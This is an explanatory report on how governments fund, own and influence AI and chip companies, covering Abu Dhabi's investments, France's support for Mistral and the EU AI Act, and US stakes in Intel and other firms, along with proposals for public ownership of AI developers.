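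The Americans involved deny wrongdoing. World Liberty said that neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the deal, and called any connection between it and the chip decisions "100% false". The White House says that there is no conflict of interest because Trump's children manage his assets in a trust, and that Witkoff has sold his stake in World Liberty. Trump said in February 2026 that his sons were handling the company, according to The Block's *President Trump says he was unaware of $500 million UAE investment*. In November he said that he knew little about it and could not tell his sons to stop, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026).

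No public document shows that anyone offered chips in return for money. The New York Times made the same point in September 2025, in a passage that White quotes, but that was before the 49% stake became known. There are also ordinary reasons for the approvals. G42 had cut its Chinese ties, the UAE had promised huge investments in the United States, and American chip and cloud companies wanted the sales. Humain received the same number of chips at the same time without any known stake in World Liberty. That comparison helps the administration's case only a little, because the Trump Organization also has property deals with a Saudi developer.

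Trump still benefits from what the trust owns, so the conflict of interest remains. His financial disclosure listed more than $196 million from a holding company, reportedly tied to an Abu Dhabi investment, according to Unchained's *The President Made $1 Billion From Crypto*. Officials decide case by case who may buy chips, so the deals could have influenced their decisions without any explicit bargain, and it would be very hard to prove whether they did.

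### Does Gulf money make American AI companies more independent?

Abu Dhabi's funds own shares in the three best-known private American frontier developers. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and xAI's $6 billion round that December, and co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. A Mubadala company also bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. How much MGX itself contributed to these rounds is mostly unknown. It will have more to spend after raising $49 billion for an AI fund in July 2026, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

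On Friedman's reasoning, having more funders should make a company freer. If the US government cancelled a developer's contracts and frightened off American investors, a rich foreign fund could keep the developer in business, but only if the fund was willing to annoy the US government. Abu Dhabi has strong reasons not to. It relies on the United States for chips and for much of its defence, and G42's access to chips is up for renewal in April 2027. The US government can also block or undo foreign investments on national security grounds. Gulf funds are therefore most likely to hold back when a company is in a dispute with the US government and needs their money.

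The money could also give Anthropic a second government to please. The hope of more investment later matters more than MGX's votes, which are unlikely to be a problem. Anthropic's February 2026 round raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so even an investor that supplied all of it would have owned less than 8%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a July 2025 message obtained by Wired that the prospect of investment in future rounds could give Gulf states some soft power over the company, but he favoured seeking the money and refusing any conditions attached.

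OpenAI has more ties to Abu Dhabi than most AI companies do. In November 2026 it signed four agreements there, including ones to use its AI for government permits and Mubadala's investments (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing a share in a new financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The ruling family is therefore both an investor in OpenAI and a customer, and it controls the company building one of OpenAI's largest foreign data centres. If OpenAI refused a request from one of the family's organisations, it could lose business with the others.

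Abu Dhabi needs OpenAI too, since a 1-gigawatt data centre is worth much less without a leading developer to use it. No public evidence shows that an Emirati investor has made an American developer change a model or drop a rule, but outsiders would probably not hear about a request that the developer quietly granted. A better test of Emirati influence would be whether American developers hold Emirati agencies to the same limits on surveillance as other customers, and whether they let outsiders check.

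## France and Mistral: a national champion in a democracy

Mistral AI, based in Paris, builds Europe's best-known general-purpose AI models. The French state has supported it with money, contracts and publicity since its first months. No French politician runs Mistral, and the state is only one of its many shareholders, whereas members of Abu Dhabi's ruling family chair the emirate's national champions.

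### Why European governments want champions

A government can help a champion by investing in it, buying its products, promoting it abroad and softening the rules it has to follow. France has done all four before. When the United States refused to let France import powerful computers for its nuclear weapons programme, President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with a plan to build up a French computer maker. That company never caught up with IBM, but Airbus, which France and Germany began backing in the 1960s, became one of the world's two big airliner makers.

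European governments still fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. In April 2026 Arnaud Caudoux of Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, told a parliamentary inquiry that Europe depended mainly on American digital suppliers and very little on Chinese ones. He also admitted that Bpifrance could not have set up France's pandemic loan scheme in two weeks without Amazon's cloud service (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). The worry about China is more about the models themselves, because a country that imports Chinese models also imports their developers' choices about what the models will output.

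### The founders and the former minister

Mistral began as a proposal for a non-profit AI laboratory backed by the French state. In the summer of 2022 Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, co-founder of the health insurer Alan, gave the two-page proposal to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) reports that he then joined Arthur Mensch and two engineers from Meta, and the group decided to start a company instead. They founded it on 28 April 2023.

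Cédric O was one of Mistral's first advisers and shareholders. He had advised President Emmanuel Macron on digital policy and then served as junior minister for digital affairs from 2019 to May 2022. An ethics authority, the HATVP, reviews any job in business that ministers take within three years of leaving office. When O set up a consultancy, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) barred him from working for or investing in companies he had dealt with as minister, and from lobbying the economy and digital ministries until May 2025. In November 2022, HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-407 du 2 novembre 2022* (2022) stopped him from joining the board of Atos, an IT company, because his office had given advice on its subsidies.

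Mistral did not exist while O was a minister, so he could not have dealt with it in office. The authority only advised him to consult it before buying stakes in digital companies. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* incorrectly says that the authority banned him from owning technology shares. The June ruling did not mention EU institutions or the president, who is not a member of the government under the French constitution. O held his Mistral shares through his consultancy and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. During that time, he and Mensch also sat on a committee that advised the prime minister on generative AI.

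French senators criticised O's role in December 2023, according to PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023). The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied the allegations and said that preventing conflicts of interest was the HATVP's job. In June 2024 the HATVP confirmed that it had opened a file on O (Electron Libre, *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O*, 2024).

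Electron Libre's *The BPI’s Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reports that Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, bought shares in Mistral's first two funding rounds, in June and December 2023, and would not disclose how much it had paid. The French state therefore had a financial interest in Mistral while negotiating the rules Mistral would have to follow.

### The dispute over general AI models

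The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI mainly by use, with stricter rules for uses such as hiring or policing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament also wanted rules for the general-purpose models that such products run on, and it voted for them in June 2023.

Mistral wanted the law to regulate products built on AI models, but not the models themselves. O defended this view before the same inquiry in May 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said that the law doesn't regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. Supporters of regulating models also argued that thousands of businesses may build products on one model, which only its developer can test thoroughly and fix.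 If the law placed duties only on those businesses, a small firm would be responsible for faults it could not find or fix.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy sent the other EU governments a joint paper that took a position close to Mistral's. The negotiators reached a deal in December, after 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final Act |
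|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all general models | Manage risks, check training data, register the model | Publish basic information under a code of conduct | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data |
| Extra duties for the most powerful models | None, since the main duties covered every model | None | Test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
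| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The extra duties apply to models that could pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Mistral's first model had about 7 billion parameters, so it would have crossed the threshold only after about 240 trillion tokens, far more than anyone used at the time. A model with 100 billion parameters crosses it after about 17 trillion, which is quite feasible today. The Act also exempts open-weight models below the threshold from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral because it published many of its models.

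### Did Mistral capture French policy?

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that Mistral, the German developer Aleph Alpha and the big American companies captured the making of the Act. Its best evidence is Mistral's access to senior officials and to Macron. Mistral had 22 employees, yet its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. Macron invited Mistral to dinner with Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard Macron announce a policy based on it the next.

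France's position had also changed. In December 2022 the EU's governments, including France's, had agreed to apply some of the rules for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems. As a minister that year, O had called for more regulation, even if Europe ended up with different rules from America's. By mid-2023 he was helping to organise an open letter in which 150 companies attacked the Act. He told the inquiry that his views had not changed at all and that the rules he opposed first appeared in September 2023. But Parliament had voted for rules on models in June. He may still have consistently favoured regulating uses rather than models, since he also wants strict rules for children's AI products, which his new company makes.

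The result fits the capture claim less well. Mistral wanted no binding rules for models, but the final Act has them, along with fines and a computing-power threshold that O still calls senseless. Parliament lost most of the broader duties it wanted, but the three governments failed to keep the rules voluntary. Mensch called the outcome "perfectly manageable", and he was probably right. He said in 2026 that Mistral, a company of about 1,000 people, had a compliance team of five.

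Other factors pushed in the same direction. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied in Brussels for months, and 78% of the meetings senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023 were with business. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. Italy joined France and Germany even though it had no comparable developer to protect, which suggests that a general fear of falling behind also mattered. The negotiators wanted a deal before the European elections of June 2024, which gave the few governments holding out more leverage.

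This was influence by the definitions Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann used for Eastern Europe, because nobody has shown that Mistral made illicit payments. It is also unclear who was directing whom. The French state had wanted a champion in computing for half a century before Mistral existed, so the company was asking for something many officials already favoured. O's connections probably helped Mistral shape the French position on one law, but they do not show that the company controlled French policy more generally.

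In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment, which made its case that softer rules would protect European independence look weaker. Microsoft's president said the talks had taken months, and Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, points out that Mistral was lobbying to loosen the Act during the same period. Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, so the overlap doesn't prove that it was lobbying for Microsoft. But lawmakers who thought they were protecting an alternative to the American companies would have wanted to know about the talks.

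### From ASML to the armed forces

In 2025 the press reported that Apple was considering buying Mistral. In *Préserver Mistral AI*, the left-wing deputy Sophia Chikirou warned the government that France would lose its technological independence if Mistral were sold to an American group. That September ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral and became its largest shareholder, with about 11%. This gave Mistral a rich European backer independent of the French government. Even without that investment, France could probably have stopped Apple, because its economy ministry can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI. This power also restricts whom Mistral's owners can sell the company to.

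In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that opened Mistral's models to all the armed services and several public research bodies. At the inquiry in May, a deputy with Anthropic's dispute with the US government in mind asked Mensch about ethical limits on military work. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch said that Mistral claimed no say over how the forces used its products. He said the company advised them on what the tools could reliably do and left the decision to the forces, which have a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks.

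Many voters would agree with him. But a supplier that sets no limits on use gives up one way of refusing the state, though it can still decline to sell. If a French government wanted to use the models for something unlawful, parliament, the courts and soldiers would have to stop it without the company's help.

Macron has personally promoted Mistral, telling television viewers in February 2025 to download its chatbot instead of ChatGPT. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) calls the company Macron's chosen standard-bearer for French innovation.

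Mistral raised another €3 billion in September 2026, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung led the round, and Bpifrance and ASML invested again, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. The new investors included Luxembourg, which also uses Mistral's products in its central administration. Another backer was the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. In November, Airbus extended its work with Mistral from aviation to cybersecurity (La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité*, 2026). Mistral's models have done less well than its fundraising, and Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* judges the company clearly behind the leaders.

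### What still separates Mistral from the state

The French state and Mistral can still refuse each other, mainly because each has alternatives. Mensch estimated that public bodies supplied about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, and French ones about 10%. The company hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, so losing every French public contract would cost it at most about €100 million a year. That would hurt but probably not ruin a company that had just raised €3 billion. The state can buy American models or run open-weight ones on its own computers.

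The state's shareholding gives it little control. Together, the investors in the September round bought at most about 14% of Mistral (€3 billion out of €21 billion), and Bpifrance was one of more than twenty. No public document gives the French state a golden share. But Bpifrance has been secretive about its first investments, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the state has at stake.

Under EU state-aid law, a member state may not favour a company in a way that distorts competition unless the Commission approves. Bpifrance can buy Mistral shares without approval if a private investor would have accepted the same terms. Investors such as Samsung pay the same price, which helps show that one would. But state-aid law generally does not cover EU money that no member state controls, so it is a weaker check on European funds that back a European champion.

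Competition authorities have opposed national champions before. In 2019 the European Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom, although the French and German governments both supported it. In 2024 Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's deal with Mistral and found that it gave Microsoft no material influence over the company.

French courts can cancel a public contract that was awarded unlawfully, and the inquiry made both Mensch and O answer questions under oath. Journalists uncovered much of what the public knows about O's shares. But CMA CGM, a shipping group and major Mistral customer, owns the news channel BFM TV.

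If Mistral became the state's only AI supplier, the loss of rivals would matter most, because the state could no longer refuse Mistral without shutting down its own services. State-aid law would also constrain the state less, since ministers could argue that they had to rescue the company at any price, and EU treaties already allow exceptions for essential security interests. A competition authority could fine Mistral for abusing its position but could not quickly create a replacement. A court might hesitate to cancel a contract on which hospitals or the army relied. The press would remain free to report, but more of the relationship would probably be secret. Bpifrance's shareholding would be a poor measure of who depended on whom, because it could stay the same size throughout these changes.

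Mistral would be in the stronger position at first, because the state would depend on it for everything, while Mistral would get only a tenth of its revenue from the state. If public contracts grew to most of Mistral's sales, neither could refuse the other, and the two would be fused.

The French state may come to depend on Mistral first in defence. Mensch told the inquiry that France could not let Anthropic's Mythos model scan the French army's code. Few other European developers offer large general models. He and O both want public buyers to favour European suppliers. Such a rule would make France less dependent on American companies, but it would make the state more dependent on Mistral unless other European developers grew too.

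Open weights are the best protection against this. If the state runs a downloaded model on its own machines, Mistral cannot switch it off in a dispute, although the state would still lose updates and expert help. In October 2026 Mistral released its Large 4 model for download. Euronews' *Mistral publie son dernier modèle d'IA* (2026) presented the release as a way for companies to gain more control over their cybersecurity. French ministries could insist on the same control in every contract.

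## US government stakes in Intel and other companies

The United States has traditionally supported companies with grants, loans, tax breaks and orders, and left share ownership to private investors. In August 2025 the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, and by December 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The US Commerce Department got its Intel shares by renegotiating grants that Intel had already won, whereas France's public investment bank invested in Mistral alongside private investors.

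### How the Intel deal came about

Intel once led the world in chipmaking, but it lost $19 billion in 2024. It was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that set aside more than $52 billion to revive American chip manufacturing. The Biden administration agreed to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion as it built and modernised factories in four states. It also promised about $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Intel had received $2.2 billion by June 2025. By then Donald Trump had called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing", and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signalled that he might withhold promised grants.

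On 7 August 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign immediately. A Republican senator had just questioned Tan's investments in Chinese technology companies. Tan met Trump at the White House four days later. *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), a shareholder's lawsuit against Intel's directors and the Commerce Department, quotes Trump's later account of the meeting. Trump said Tan had come in "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

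The lawsuit has also made some of Intel's internal records public. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) relays a WIRED report on them. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The lawyer accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that the administration's support could help Intel, for example in winning customers. According to the minutes, the directors did not find the proposed terms attractive as they stood. They approved the deal two days later, on 22 August. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate, and won the immediate release of the grants.

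### The terms

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a notice to investors, sets out the agreement. The government would pay Intel $8.87 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in remaining factory grants and $3.17 billion from Secure Enclave. In return, Intel would issue 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47 each. These shares equalled 9.9% of those that existed before the deal, or about 9% of the total after it.

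Intel received the $5.7 billion on 27 August and handed over 274.6 million shares. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, where a third party holds them until Intel gets the Secure Enclave money. One share leaves escrow for every $20 the government pays. If the programme ends for any reason before all the money is paid, the government receives half of the remaining shares for nothing and Intel cancels the other half.

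This clause can reward the government for not paying. Suppose it has paid none of the Secure Enclave money yet. It can pay $3.17 billion and get 158.7 million shares, or pay nothing and get 79.4 million. The two choices are worth the same at about $40 a share. Below that price the government gains more by withholding the money, and Intel traded at about $25 when it signed. Officials want the chips, so they would probably pay anyway, but the clause gives Intel little protection if they change their minds.

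The government also received warrants, which give it the right to buy 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each within five years. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. At a share price of $56, the warrants would be worth about $8.7 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. They therefore discourage Intel from selling its factories, and the penalty grows as the share price rises.

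The government has no seat on Intel's board. It must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against anything the board opposes. About two weeks after Trump demanded Tan's resignation, his administration thus agreed to vote for Tan whenever the board nominated him. The government can vote freely on breaches of the deal, on anything that would stop Intel from keeping the deal, and on any attempt to end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The last exception would cover a shareholder revolt against government influence. On most other questions, the voting commitment protects Intel's managers from shareholders, and Paisner argues that this gave the directors a private benefit.

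The government gave up several conditions of its old grant agreement in the new deal, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August. Intel no longer has to reach construction milestones before it is paid, follow workforce policies beyond those the law requires, or share part of its free cash flow if a project does better than expected. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the deal also removed the clawback terms. This is mostly right, but the government may still reclaim money if Intel breaks one of the surviving rules. These include a ban on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks and limits on Intel's expansion in some foreign countries.

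Intel gave the government shares that Trump valued at about $11 billion when he announced the deal, and received $8.9 billion in cash. On those figures, its other shareholders would have been about $2 billion better off if Intel had refused the deal and received none of the cash. The true loss was smaller, because reports of the talks had already pushed up the share price, and Intel would have had to offer a discount to any buyer of so many shares. Intel also got its money sooner and with fewer conditions. But the price alone does not easily explain why the directors agreed. They probably also hoped for the government's goodwill or feared what would happen without it.

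### What the stake is worth, and the incentive it creates

By June 2026, Intel's shares were worth almost seven times what the government had paid for them, but they then lost most of that gain. The June and November prices come from Phillips (2026), *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, and the July value comes from Roytburg.

| Date | Share price | Value of 433.3 million shares | Gain over cost |
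|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (deal price) | $20.47 | $8.9bn | none |
| 22 June 2026 | $140.94 | $61.1bn | $52.2bn |
| Late July 2026 | about $97 | $42bn | $33bn |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4bn | $15.5bn |

Each $10 move in Intel's share price changes the value of the government's stake by $4.3 billion, or by $2.7 billion counting only the shares Intel handed over at closing.

Many government decisions can move Intel's share price. Tariffs on imported chips would hurt rivals such as AMD, whose chips are mostly made in Taiwan. Export rules determine how much AMD and Nvidia can sell in China, and Pentagon orders could help fill Intel's factories. If one of these decisions raised Intel's share price by 10% from its November level, the government would gain about $2.4 billion on paper. A rival that lost business as a result would have no good way of knowing whether officials had acted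 to protect national security or to raise the value of the government's shares.

These sums are small for the government as a whole, which spends roughly $7 trillion a year, or $4.3 billion about every five hours. Officials therefore have little budgetary reason to distort chip policy, but a president may care more about the political credit. In July 2026 Trump told CNBC, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." A president who has boasted about a gain has a reason to avoid decisions that would shrink it.

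The earlier grants already gave the government an interest in Intel's success, since officials wanted the factories built. Owning shares also gives it an interest in Intel's profits and in how Intel does against its competitors.

### MP Materials, US Steel, quantum computing and Nvidia

On 26 July 2026, Roytburg counted 30 deals, worth $26.7 billion, in which the US government took stakes in companies. Four days later, *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026) counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion. 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, put the total at 43 deals and about $30 billion by late October. Intel accounts for almost a third of the money. The other holdings include stakes in chip and mineral companies and 35% of a company competing for oil business in Venezuela.

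In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths go into the magnets in motors, missiles and drones, and China dominates their production. The Pentagon also guaranteed MP a minimum price for ten years and promised that it or commercial customers would buy all the magnets from a new factory. The deal made the Pentagon both MP's largest shareholder and the guarantor of its sales, so the company would find it very hard to refuse the Pentagon anything.

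The US government paid nothing for its golden share in US Steel. Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, accepted the arrangement in June 2025 to win approval for its purchase of US Steel. According to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, the share gives the government vetoes over certain business decisions but no conventional economic interest. For example, the president can block some plant closures or a move of the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

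In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick told the company he would use the golden share to block the plan, and US Steel dropped it. This is the clearest known case of a stake changing what a company did. The government has no comparable right at Intel. The workers in Granite City benefited, at least for a time. But the company lost control over a decision that owners normally make, and an official could use the same veto to favour a mill in a state that mattered in the next election.

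The Commerce Department announced nine quantum computing deals in a single week in 2026. Roytburg describes them as closer to outlines than signed agreements. Quantum computers may eventually solve some problems that ordinary computers can't, but the companies building them still have small revenues and depend on investors' confidence. An announcement of government support can raise their share prices before the government has paid for anything.

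The government's arrangement with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, involves no shares. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Lawyers quickly pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that export control law forbids charging for licences. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the government got 25%. The following month, instead of charging for exports, he imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

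A 25% charge on $1 billion of chip sales brings the government $250 million. The money is a poor reason to sell chips that would strengthen China's armed forces, and the government has no security reason to restrict chips that are harmless. Supporters reply that a partial risk can justify a partial charge. But a charge doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, and it means the government loses revenue when officials refuse a licence.

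### Legal authority and public records

Congress has explicitly authorised only a few federal bodies to own shares in companies. The main one is the Development Finance Corporation, which it created in 2018 to invest in poorer countries. For most other stakes, officials rely on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and similar laws. Earlier administrations used these laws for grants, loans and subsidies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, whose author ran industrial policy at the Pentagon from 2023 to 2025. Intel warned its investors that Congress, a court or a later administration could find its deal with the government unauthorised and void.

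Paisner argues that no law lets the Commerce Department demand shares in return for a grant. The department moved his case from a Delaware state court to a federal one in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). A judge is due to hear it on 10 December.

The nearest precedent is from 2008, when the Federal Reserve took almost 80% of the insurer AIG as a condition of an emergency loan. A large shareholder sued, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no power to demand the shares. He awarded no damages, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. Two years later an appeals court dismissed the claim, saying that it belonged to AIG rather than to the shareholder. Paisner may avoid this problem because he is suing on Intel's behalf, but he has to persuade the court to let him act for a company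 whose directors don't want to sue. Companies that have accepted a deal with the government rarely have a reason to challenge it, so courts may never rule clearly on whether doubtful stakes are legal.

The government also publishes no complete list of the stakes. At least four agencies hold them, and a Treasury spokesperson told Roytburg that agencies report them "in different ways". The fullest record is Hillman's tracker at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Many of the smaller companies are private and file nothing with the stock market regulator. Federal budget rules treat a share purchase as money spent, so no budget document shows changes in the value of the Intel stake.

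Congress built much more oversight into the bank rescue of 2008. The Troubled Asset Relief Program, a fund of up to $700 billion, had a congressional panel, regular audits by the Government Accountability Office and a special inspector general who reported every quarter. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that taxpayers weren't being told what the banks did with their money. Oversight didn't stop political pressure either. In March 2009 the Obama administration made the chief executive of General Motors resign before it would lend the company more.

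But Congress had authorised the rescue, and officials said from the start that they wanted to sell the shares. The Treasury sold its last General Motors shares in 2013. The Trump administration has given no end date for its stakes. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, called the Intel deal "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund", a permanent state investment fund like Norway's or Abu Dhabi's.

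### The case for the stakes

Supporters say that if the public pays for a company's factories, it should share in the company's success. Lutnick criticised the Biden administration for giving chipmakers money without any return for taxpayers, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Intel Stake Without Governance Rights, Lutnick Says* (2025). The original Intel grant did include the cash-flow share, but Intel would have paid this only if its projects did unusually well. The government's Intel shares have already produced a paper gain of $15.5 billion, though it bought them at a very good moment. A fair test would also count the failures in the portfolio, which is difficult without a public ledger.

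The supply argument is strongest for companies like MP. Private investors have been reluctant to fund rare-earth plants because Chinese producers can push prices down and bankrupt a new competitor. The former Pentagon official thinks stakes can be useful in such industries, but wants Congress to define when the government may take them and to outlaw conflicts of interest. Loans, guaranteed prices or long-term orders could also provide much of the protection that stakes offer. In MP's case, the guaranteed price probably did more than the shares to make the new factory possible.

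Supporters also point to the passive terms of the Intel deal. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) criticised the same terms, saying that Intel had received billions with "no meaningful strings attached", and asked for safeguards for workers and taxpayers. Such safeguards would give the public more for its money, but they would also give officials more ways to direct the company.

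### Favouritism, pressure and the president's own shares

Taiwan's TSMC and America's Micron also had CHIPS Act grants, but officials told The Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that they had no plans to ask for shares in these companies, which were both increasing their investments in the United States. The distinction may be sensible, but the government had not published it as a rule, so no company could have known in advance whether it would have to give up shares. By Hayek's standard, this is the kind of case-by-case decision that lets officials reward some companies and punish others.

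The government can put pressure on managers without owning any shares, as it did when Trump called for Tan's resignation. In a more recent case, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports about his private life raised national security concerns. Trump called for his return, and the board reinstated him within hours (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman) reports that Trump had joined a board meeting by phone to argue for Huang. Nvidia said it had relied on senior officials' assurances that his return posed no security risk.

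The directors may have wanted Huang back anyway, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30% that day. But Nvidia needs the government's permission to sell its best chips in many countries, so any president's advice carries more weight than a shareholder's.

Trump also has a personal financial interest in some of these companies. Roytburg reports that ethics filings show accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. CBS News found that he owned millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares while he was pushing for Huang's return. The White House says, as it did about World Liberty, that his children manage his assets in a trust. Nobody has alleged insider trading at Intel, and the main federal conflict-of-interest law doesn't apply to presidents. But Trump, like anyone else, can see what he owns in the public filings, so he can know when a decision would raise the value of his holdings.

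### Effects so far

No published study has measured how the government's stake affected Intel's customers or rivals. Less than four weeks after the government deal, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel, and the two companies planned to design chips together. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part in the agreement with Intel. He may be right, but Nvidia had good reason to want the government's favour, and the Commerce Department's lawyer had told Intel that government support could help with customers.

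Intel's data centre revenue grew by 78% in its latest reported quarter, but demand for AI was lifting the whole industry. The share prices of two other chip designers, Arm and Marvell, also reached records in June 2026 and have since fallen by 60% and 55%, compared with 60% for Intel. This suggests that the market for AI chips has affected Intel's share price more than the government's shareholding has.

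The boom also made Intel less dependent on federal money. In August 2026 it sold about 242 million new shares at $95 each, according to Boardroom Alpha, raising $23 billion, more than two and a half times what the government had promised it a year earlier. Together with Nvidia's purchase, the sale reduced the government's holding to roughly 8%. Intel could now afford to lose a government grant, but it still had to take tariffs and export rules into account. The stake may even be a burden abroad. Intel made 76% of its sales outside the United States in 2024, and it has warned investors that foreign governments could impose extra restrictions on it because the US government is a large shareholder.

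Trump has raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia. As of 1 December 2026, he had not proposed it to the company, and officials had not disclosed a size or price, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Nvidia has no large unpaid grant that the government could convert into shares, and a 10% stake would cost hundreds of billions of dollars at market prices. The government would have to find that money or offer something else Nvidia wants, such as easier access to China. Some politicians also want the government to own part of frontier developers such as OpenAI.

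## Proposals for the US government to own AI developers

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all suggested giving the American public shares in the leading AI developers. The government got its Intel shares by renegotiating grants, but it had promised these developers no comparable grants, so it would have to get their shares through a gift, a purchase or a tax. By early December 2026, no developer had announced an agreement to hand over shares.

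### The proposals of 2026

Altman first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund". The fund would invest in AI developers and in businesses that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*).

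Senator Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, proposed that the public should have half of the shares in the big AI companies and a say in how they behave. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article from early June, he argued that developers had built their models from books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without asking or paying the millions of people who created them.

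His bill followed on 18 June. According to its official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, any company with at least $200 million a year in sales of AI services, AI computing or advanced robotics would owe a one-time tax of 50% of its equity, paid in shares. A seven-member commission would manage and vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would initially give every American more than $1,000 a year.

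Some of the terms would be hard to carry out. Companies such as Google would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else, whereas AT&T took two years to split up after agreeing to in 1982. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but at $200 million it would have to give up half its shares, so founders near the threshold would have a reason to stop growing or sell to a larger company. Moving abroad would not help them if they still managed the company from the United States or kept mostly the same shareholders. The founders of Manus had a similar experience when they moved from China to Singapore.

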